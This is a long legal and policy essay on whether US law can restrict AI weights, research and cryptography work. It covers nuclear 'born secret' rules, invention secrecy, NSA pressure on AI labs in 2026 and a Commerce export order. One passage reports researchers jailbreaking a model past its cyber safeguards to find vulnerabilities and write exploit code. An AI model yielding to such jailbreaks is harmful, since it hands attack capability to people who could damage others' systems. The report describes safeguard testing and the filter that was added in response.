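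Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, defends what AI systems write rather than their weights. Barthold mainly argues that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring people to send in a postcard before receiving communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold also treats a developer's choice of training data and safety rules as a form of editing.

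Someone could extend this to weights by arguing that banning them cuts off a channel through which people get information. Barthold makes a similar point with *Smith v. California* (1959), where the Court refused to hold a bookseller strictly liable for every book in his shop because he would then stock fewer books. But a right to read a model's answers doesn't clearly include a right to a copy of the model, especially if the public can use other models. Barthold dismisses *TikTok* in a footnote as an embarrassment, but lower courts have to follow it.

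Rozenshtein's side will probably win on weights, because people publish them mainly so that others can run the model. A court could also avoid choosing a side, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*, by assuming that the First Amendment applies and upholding a well-supported restriction under intermediate scrutiny.

### What a publication ban would have to prove

The government therefore has the most room to restrict weights and the least to restrict papers. That works while training is expensive, because a paper is of limited use to someone who can't afford the computing. If training became cheap, papers would be more dangerous than weights, because any capable reader could produce the weights.

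To block publication of a learning algorithm, the government would probably have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a standard that Mark and Scher take from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. Irreparability would be the easiest part to show, because nobody can take back a published method. Directness would be harder, because somebody would have to implement the method, find data, train a system and then misuse it or lose control of it before anyone came to harm. The government would also need evidence that the algorithm works as feared. The judge in *United States v. Progressive*, who stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, already knew that such bombs work. For a learning algorithm, the most convincing evidence would come from training the system that the government wants to prevent.

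Congress could instead avoid the rule against prior restraint by punishing authors after publication, but a law aimed at the content of papers would still face strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher see some support for the government in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A court could therefore accept a future danger as a compelling interest. But a paper addressed to the whole world is independent speech, and Blackman points out that the Court disclaimed any power to ban such speech merely because terrorists might benefit from it.

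The government would also have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Cheap training would help its case, because once chip controls fail, a challenger can no longer point to them as the milder alternative. The challenger could still propose limits on releasing weights, or penalties for misuse, and the government would have to explain why those wouldn't be enough.

Finally, the government would have to persuade a judge that the ban could keep dangerous people from getting the method, which is harder when the algorithm is short. Blackman reports that people downloaded the gun files more than 100,000 times before Defense Distributed took them down, and that the files were still easy to find in 2020, after five years of lawsuits. Protesters in the 1990s put an encryption program only a few lines long on a T-shirt. Someone could memorise a learning algorithm that fits on a few pages,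 explain it over the phone or rewrite it in another programming language.

Drafting the ban would be difficult for the same reason. New Jersey's law survived a vagueness challenge because it covers digital models and instructions that can program a printer to make a gun. A learning algorithm has no such fixed form. People could get around a ban on the exact text by paraphrasing it, while a ban on the idea would reach lectures, textbooks and private conversations, and a court would be unlikely to call it narrow. Congress would also have to describe the forbidden method clearly enough for researchers to know what they may not publish, and for a short algorithm, that description could give away much of the secret.

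## Nuclear secrecy and proposals to classify AI research

A US atomic energy law dating from 1946 makes some scientific knowledge secret no matter who discovers it. It is the main precedent for proposals to classify AI research. Nuclear secrecy began a few years earlier, when physicists decided for themselves to stop publishing.

### The physicists' silence

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, feared a German bomb and from February 1939 urged colleagues not to publish their work on fission. As Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, most American and British researchers were willing. But communication with the French group broke down, some Americans saw no need for secrecy, and the plan failed that year.

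In April 1940 a Navy admiral suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, and said the government would do nothing. That June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. It sent sensitive papers to only a few researchers, and journals would eventually print them with their original dates so that nobody lost credit for a discovery.

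One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks publishing the American result might have changed the German programme significantly. Secrecy worked partly by luck, because it kept the Germans from discovering their own mistake. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, inferred that the Americans were probably building a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

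The arrangement took away little of the physicists' freedom. There were few of them, they mostly agreed with its aim, they expected to publish later, and nobody threatened them with prison.

### Secret from birth

Congress replaced this kind of restraint with law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. But the two proved hard to separate, and the final act covered both. It created a category called Restricted Data, covering "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

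Under ordinary classification, an authorised official must judge that disclosing a piece of information would damage national security, and can classify only what the government owns, produces or controls. Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if no official has reviewed it and its creator has no connection to the government. The government can decide only whether to release it. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

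The act doesn't forbid anyone to work out a bomb design, but a physicist without a security clearance who did so could not lawfully show it to others and, Quist notes, might not even be allowed to keep it. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that injury. The government can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to violate the act.

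Congress loosened nuclear secrecy in 1954 because industry needed nuclear information to build power stations. The new act kept born secrecy but let officials release data that posed no "undue risk", whereas the old act had allowed release only if it did no harm at all. Since 1998, regulations have required the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary to personally make any decision that privately created information is Restricted Data, and to do so in writing. This procedure is closer to ordinary classification, and it at least gives a researcher a decision to challenge. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a way to separate isotopes with lasers.

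For decades the government controlled nuclear research and publication mostly through requests. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to give up private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and they did. The law also had a chilling effect on people the commission never contacted. James Newman and Byron Miller, who had worked on the 1946 act, wrote in 1948 that scientists feared breaking it by publishing any finding at all.

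### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The government argued that he had combined publicly available information in a way that revealed something new. On 9 March the trial judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication after hearing both sides. Later that month, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) replaced that order with a preliminary injunction, which would last until a full trial.

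Warren relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down a law that Minnesota had used to shut down a scandal sheet, but said the government could stop a newspaper from printing, for example, the location of troops in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Court let two newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. In its joint opinion, the Court said little more than that the government had not met its heavy burden. The test of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only one other justice joined.

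Warren found that Morland's article failed both tests. He compared the bomb's technical details to the troop movements in *Near*. He thought the Pentagon Papers were different because they were history and no statute had authorised the government to stop their publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised an injunction. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement with the article's help, but he thought it might let a medium-sized country build one faster.

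That is well short of the certain damage Stewart required. Warren seems to have been moved more by the stakes. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes him as saying that a mistake against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, while a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On that reasoning, even a small chance of catastrophe justifies an injunction, and the government could make the same argument about any technology that might kill everyone. A judge who reasoned like Warren would probably uphold a ban on dangerous AI research, though one who took Stewart's wording literally probably would not.

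No higher court chose between them. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing essentially the same information, and the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The magazine ran the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

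By Quist's account, the government has never taken another uncooperative private party to court over Restricted Data. Born secrecy is therefore still law, but its constitutionality is unsettled. The case showed that a trial judge would stop a publication under the act, but it did not establish that the government can permanently control an idea someone pieced together from public sources, or that it could have punished Morland after the article came out.

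### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suppress inventions in any field, but only when someone applies for a patent. If the head of an interested agency thinks publishing an application would harm national security, the patent commissioner must order the applicant to keep the invention secret. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes three kinds of order. One mainly prevents unlawful exports, one treats the application like other classified material, and a general order covers everything else. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely.

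The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Of these, 356 were new, nearly three times as many as the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video about these orders, puts the total for fiscal 2025 at 6,543. Most of the affected inventions appear to be military. Only 18 of the orders in fiscal 2025 applied to private inventors with no government ties, but the Federation calls such orders "constitutionally suspect" because they are prior restraints on private citizens.

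An inventor can petition the patent office to change or lift a secrecy order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency concerned. Inventors can also claim compensation, but it is hard to win because they have to prove what they lost on a product they were never allowed to sell. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014. They settled the next year for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

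Secrecy orders also harm other researchers. Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues found in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023) that inventions kept under secrecy orders for five years received 45% fewer citations on average, and their citations never caught up after the orders ended.

The act would do little to contain a learning algorithm, because a researcher could publish it without applying for a patent.

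### How far universities are protected

Federal policy keeps university research open by default. In September 1985, after Pentagon officials had pressed scientists to withdraw unclassified papers from conferences, President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, this research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work. It may not restrict unclassified work unless a statute allows it.

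NSDD-189 protects researchers from vague demands to treat unclassified findings as sensitive. It protects them much less from a classification scheme, since it names classification as the proper means of control. A president can revoke it, and Congress can override it. It also doesn't cover research that companies fund and keep private, which includes much of the leading work on AI.

The Constitution also protects academic freedom, though less than the term suggests. In *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the contempt conviction of a Marxist economist who had refused to answer a state official's questions about a lecture. Ten years later, in *Keyishian v. Board of Regents*, the Court struck down New York's loyalty rules for teachers and called academic freedom a special concern of the First Amendment. Both cases were about political belief, and the Court did not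 address how academic freedom applies when the government considers a scientific result dangerous.

Lower courts disagree about who holds the right to academic freedom. In *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000), a federal appeals court held that any academic freedom beyond the ordinary rights of citizens belongs to the university, not the professor. Another appeals court held in 2014 that the First Amendment protects a public university professor's academic writing even though it is part of the job. In a 1991 case closer to AI research, a trial judge ruled that the government could not make Stanford seek approval before publishing preliminary results from a federally funded study of an artificial heart.

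Mark and Scher's view that the First Amendment protects academic AI research is probably right about publishing, where a professor has at least the free-speech rights of any other author. Whether the protection covers the research itself is less certain. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to run experiments, so a rule against training a certain kind of system would be easier to defend than a rule against describing one.

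### Extending secrecy to AI

Some AI systems may already fall under nuclear secrecy law. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that a model that writes instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it combined only public sources. If a company runs the model on its own servers and can filter its answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. But if anyone can download the weights and extract the information, the weights might be born secret too. A developer who doesn't know exactly what a model contains could then break the law by releasing it.

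The developer might deny having had any reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren more or less assumed that the magazine had such a reason once the government had shown that the article was dangerous. Many AI companies have also warned publicly that their models could help people build weapons, which would make it hard for them to claim ignorance. But no court has applied the act this way, and it covers only nuclear information, so it couldn't stop anyone from publishing a learning algorithm.

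Mark and Scher acknowledge that Congress would need to pass a new law for this. They outline a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, in which agencies could classify kinds of AI research wherever people do it, and researchers could publish only after the government declassified their findings. The scheme would work alongside a separate licensing system for AI models.

Classifying AI research would not be enough to stop its publication. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the newspapers got them, and the newspapers still won the right to publish them. The government would have to go to court and meet Stewart's test. Mark and Scher warn that no clear precedent allows an injunction based on speculative risks, even existential ones. Prosecuting people after publication is also difficult, because a public trial can reveal more of the secret.

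Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt the scheme from much of the usual rulemaking procedure. White House reviews and public comment can take about eight months, during which AI may change a great deal. But public comment would also let researchers learn that a rule was coming and point out any harmless work it covered. Courts generally require licensing schemes that restrict speech to have clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and to put the burden of proof on the government. A born-secret rule for AI would lack all of these safeguards unless Congress added them.

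The MIRI treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues goes further than the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the sharing of nuclear information. Governments would prohibit AI research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, though people could keep using current AI systems that are safe. In his later paper on verification, Scher suggests that the ban might cover general-purpose AI research and perhaps chip design, but he leaves the exact boundaries open.

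Those boundaries would largely determine how much the treaty restricted academic freedom. A ban on research that weakens verification could cover a method for training AI on scattered home computers, but it could also cover a paper showing that the inspectors' equipment doesn't work. Congress failed to separate basic from technical knowledge in 1946, when the subject was a few kinds of material and one kind of weapon. A learning algorithm is harder to isolate because it draws on statistics, neuroscience and ordinary programming. A treaty wouldn't avoid the constitutional problem, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties can't override the Bill of Rights.

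### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. The comparison holds while training is expensive. But if training becomes cheap, the comparison counts against classifying AI research, because nuclear secrecy never had to work without control of materials.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. The government classified the design, but Phillips concluded that it should guard plutonium better. Morland's article has been public since 1979, and no terrorist group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb. Anyone building a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large industrial effort that other countries can often detect.

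American policy has reflected this since 1954, when Congress began letting more nuclear information out and relied on safeguards to keep other countries from diverting reactor material into weapons. AI policy would have to move in the opposite direction, from controlling materials to controlling knowledge. A single leak of the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects could give thousands of people everything they lacked. Mark and Scher concede that the barriers to building AI are much lower than those to building nuclear weapons and may fall further, and that secrecy would be very hard to enforce.

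Classifying AI research would also affect more people than nuclear secrecy does. Most people who need to know how a hydrogen bomb works are employed by governments or their contractors and accept secrecy as a condition of the job. AI researchers are spread across universities, companies and countries, and an American law would bind only some of them. They could also discover a classified algorithm independently, perhaps with the help of AI systems that do research. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach even for nuclear secrets once ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct them. They suggest focusing on later steps instead.

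### What delay is worth

The best reply is that secrecy can work without lasting forever. The physicists of 1940 could not keep the properties of graphite secret permanently, but a few years were enough. Warren also wanted to delay the spread of knowledge, since he feared only that the article would speed up another country's work. The MIRI treaty is itself meant to delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely.

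How long secrecy would delay a discovery depends heavily on how many people are looking for it. Suppose that each of 10 capable groups has a 2% chance each year of finding a withheld algorithm, independently of the others. The first would find it after about five years on average, or about six months if there were 100 such groups. These numbers are only illustrative, and secrecy might lengthen the wait by keeping groups from learning from one another, while leaks would shorten it. But the example suggests why secrecy that worked for a handful of physics laboratories might cause a much shorter delay in a field with tens of thousands of skilled researchers.

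Even a six-month delay could be valuable if governments and companies used it to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences. Without such a plan, researchers would give up their freedom to publish and the public would face the same danger slightly later. Secrecy could also make the delay less useful, because outside scientists couldn't check whether the algorithm was dangerous or help make it safe.

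The argument that secrecy gains time also supports only a temporary restriction, and temporary secrecy has a poor record of ending. Invention secrecy orders formally expire after a year, yet the government rescinded only 81 of them in the five years to 2024 while imposing 674 new ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An AI secrecy law meant to gain time would need a fixed end date, after which the government could keep a paper secret only by bringing new evidence to a judge.

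## The NSA's 2026 proposals on AI cryptography research

No American law makes mathematics secret from the moment it is created, as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear weapon designs. But in the autumn of 2026, three leading AI companies reportedly suspended a branch of mathematical research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. The agency is now considering rules that would go much further.

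### From the discoveries to the proposed rules

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve, so AI that is good at mathematics could threaten it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption used online. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer. Google also reported progress, but less. None of the companies had broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

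Anthropic has been on hold since October and Google since November, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The date of OpenAI's pause is less clear. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to Faisal's *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (2026).

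That report came out on 30 November, the same day Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on two post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. Either Anthropic had finished this work before its pause or the pause didn't cover it. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies stopped.

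On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. It cited recent discoveries disclosed by AI companies, as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). But the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices also said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Otto linked the warning to the attack Anthropic had just announced. Three days later, however, the joint statement explained that the government had meant the undisclosed weaknesses, which don't affect the post-quantum standards.

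Outlets disagree about how forceful the NSA was. Wheatley's (2026) headline, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, says the agency "told" the companies to halt, and Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) says it "directed" them to limit their work. But Reuters and VandeHei describe a request, as does the New York Times report of 3 December, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. By the Times's account, the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

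"Request" is therefore the better-supported word, although the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the arrangement sound less optional when he told a podcast on 6 December that decisions about who sees such work, and when, were the kind the government "correctly has decided they get to make".

### Three proposals

The NSA has shared its proposed rules with AI companies, according to the Reuters report in Geo News. Reuters couldn't establish whether the government intends them to be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. On 8 December Democracy Now! still described the agency's legal authority as unclear.

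One proposal would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. Clearances generally go only to US citizens, so companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or reserve the work for Americans. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified the work. Something similar happened in 1987, when the Army had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by three Israeli researchers who had already lectured on their invention. The government soon withdrew the order. The clearance rule would mainly burden academic freedom and the due process rights of anyone denied a clearance without a fair hearing.

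It would also be an unusual use of clearances, which people normally need to see the government's secrets, because these secrets would come from a company's own mathematics. Officials can't ordinarily classify information outside the government's control, so the NSA would probably need a new statute or contracts that gave it control over the research. The small team it reportedly asked for could work under such a contract, though nobody has reported that one exists.

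The NSA is also considering limits on how far commercial AI users can look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. These limits would affect many more people, including students, security consultants and businesses that want to test their own software. Democracy Now! says academic researchers would lose access to AI tools for encryption research. The limits would burden academic freedom and, if courts accept Barthold's argument about AI output, the right to receive information.

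The proposals would also affect privacy, because a company can't refuse forbidden requests without inspecting what its customers ask. AI companies already screen requests for other dangers, but if the government required the screening, a customer could argue that the company was searching on the government's behalf, which Google was not doing in *Miller*. The screening would also stop legitimate work, since a person checking a bank's encryption may ask the same questions as a person planning to rob the bank. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

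Under the remaining proposal, the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking work. This would mostly affect the companies and their researchers. The burden on speech depends on whether a company would need the agency's approval before publishing, which nobody has reported. Requiring approval would be a prior restraint, while requiring only that the company send the NSA a copy would compel disclosure but leave it free to publish.

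A first look could also harm people who have never heard of the research. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might want to exploit a weakness before anyone fixed it. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, an article for a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) recalls that the agency secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys. After leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed this in 2013, the government withdrew the algorithm involved. A first-look rule would be easier to defend if it set a deadline for warning the people whose systems were at risk.

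### The agency's earlier dispute with academics

The NSA had a similar conflict with university researchers in the 1970s, when academics began publishing serious work on cryptography. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to a professional engineering association, without mentioning his employer. He warned that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings could violate the arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, was due to attend one of these meetings with two graduate students. On the advice of a university lawyer, he presented their papers himself, because Stanford could protect a tenured professor more easily than a student.

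Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1978 that using the export rules to license cryptography research was unconstitutional. That year the government also imposed secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, one of them by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. It lifted both after public protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried to negotiate. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel.

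The group's 1981 report recommended a trial of voluntary review, in which authors could choose to send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency would respond promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. If an author disagreed, a five-member committee could examine the paper and make a recommendation. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could still publish even if the agency or the committee objected. Davida still dissented, arguing that the NSA should stay ahead of other countries instead of holding researchers back.

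Some authors took part for several years, but the practice faded as cryptography spread through universities and industry. In one of its last well-known cases, in 1989, Xerox sent the NSA a paper on encryption by its employee Ralph Merkle, who had been one of Hellman's two students in 1977. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed, but John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, got a copy from someone else and posted it online.

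The 1981 system protected authors much better than the 2026 pause seems to. Authors knew the terms, could ask outsiders to review a disagreement and kept the final decision. In 2026 the NSA reportedly dealt with companies, which can decide for all their researchers at once. Reuters' sources say AI researchers and cryptographers have complained about the pause, but nobody has described a procedure for contesting it.

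### A request leaves no order to challenge

The First Amendment lets officials try to persuade people not to publish something, but it doesn't let them use threats. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked him in advance for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done about the titles. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, and it let the publishers sue even though the notices had gone to the distributor.

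The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association claimed that New York's top insurance regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. In such cases, judges consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient and mentioned consequences, and whether the recipient took the message as a threat.

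Nobody has reported that the NSA threatened an AI company, but VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model may find it hard to refuse a request about research. That would support a claim of coercion, but a court would still want evidence of what officials said and how the companies understood it.

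Someone would also have to bring the case. The companies are the obvious plaintiffs, but Altman has publicly supported the government's role. Their employees have a weaker claim, since the First Amendment doesn't stop a private employer from deciding what its staff work on. An outside cryptographer who lost access to an AI model could sue, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would be an obstacle. In that case, two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled against them without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The platforms had been moderating such posts for their own reasons, and the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had caused the particular harm they alleged or was likely to cause more.

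AI companies also have their own reasons to withhold dangerous work. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse. In the 2026 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to their findings and won't publish their methods, but also that they consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. An outsider would struggle to prove which restrictions the companies would have adopted anyway. The cryptographer would have one advantage over the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because the NSA reportedly asked a few named companies to stop work on a single subject.

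A formal rule would restrict researchers more openly, but it would give them something to challenge. The government would then have to meet the demanding test for prior restraints before it could suppress a finding.

### How much time a pause can buy

The best argument for a pause is that replacing encryption takes years. An executive order directs agencies to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum encryption by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Until then, a published attack could expose systems that their owners cannot fix quickly. The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, and no upgrade will protect the copies they already have.

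Stopping the research also leaves less to steal. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could take the companies' work and build on it. Secrecy about attacks on encryption could also have a natural end, unlike secrecy about a learning algorithm, because an attack loses most of its value once people stop using the vulnerable encryption.

Critics reply that other people will find the same mathematics. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would simply do the research Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The joint statement cites a similar argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It also says that two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which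 suggests a third could do the same.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, then long before 2030 Chinese companies will have models as capable as the ones that found these weaknesses. Even Anthropic and OpenAI's schedule for their own systems, which runs to the first half of 2027, might be too slow. The general lag between models is only a rough guide to progress in code-breaking, since a company also has to choose to work on it and pay for the computing. But it suggests that a pause could give organisations a few extra months, when most need years.

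Castro argues that defenders would also lose, because they need researchers to find weaknesses before criminals and foreign governments do. Castro cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993, with the government holding the keys. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist outside the government, found a serious flaw, and the administration eventually dropped the chip.

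This argument is especially strong for the post-quantum standards, which the whole migration depends on. According to Otto, Anthropic's recent work left the company "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. If there is a worse flaw, governments and companies would be much better off learning of it before they finish rebuilding their systems, but a pause on all AI cryptography research would stop people from looking for it.

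There is therefore a much stronger case for keeping particular attack methods secret while people replace the affected systems than for stopping the research. Security researchers often keep such methods secret already, and doing so requires no clearances and no limits on students or consultants. The intelligence officials' fear of theft supports tighter security at the companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI say they have introduced.

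Even the broader pause was possible only because advanced AI is expensive to train, so the NSA could reach much of the field by talking to three companies. In the 1970s it had to deal with academics one by one, and it would have to again if training became cheap.

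## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

On 12 June 2026, a few months before companies agreed to the NSA's request for a pause, the Commerce Department ordered one of them, Anthropic, to bar foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model.

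### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

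Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter, which Bloomberg obtained and reported on in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and applied to the company's own foreign employees too.

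The two sides disagree about what led to the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He also said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

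Lutnick withdrew the order in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

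By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power to run its own tests.

### How a chat became an export

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technical knowledge that could also serve military purposes. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly common in the chip trade,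 where they usually concern particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

The letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence, which applies to specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this an odd choice for an order that also covered Canadians and Germans, and notes that Lutnick never identified the military-intelligence use he feared. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

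Commerce still had to show that using a model involves an export. Sending an item out of the country is an export, but when somebody in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer comes back. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce needed the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* excludes object code, the compiled form of a program, from this rule. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one in speech or writing.

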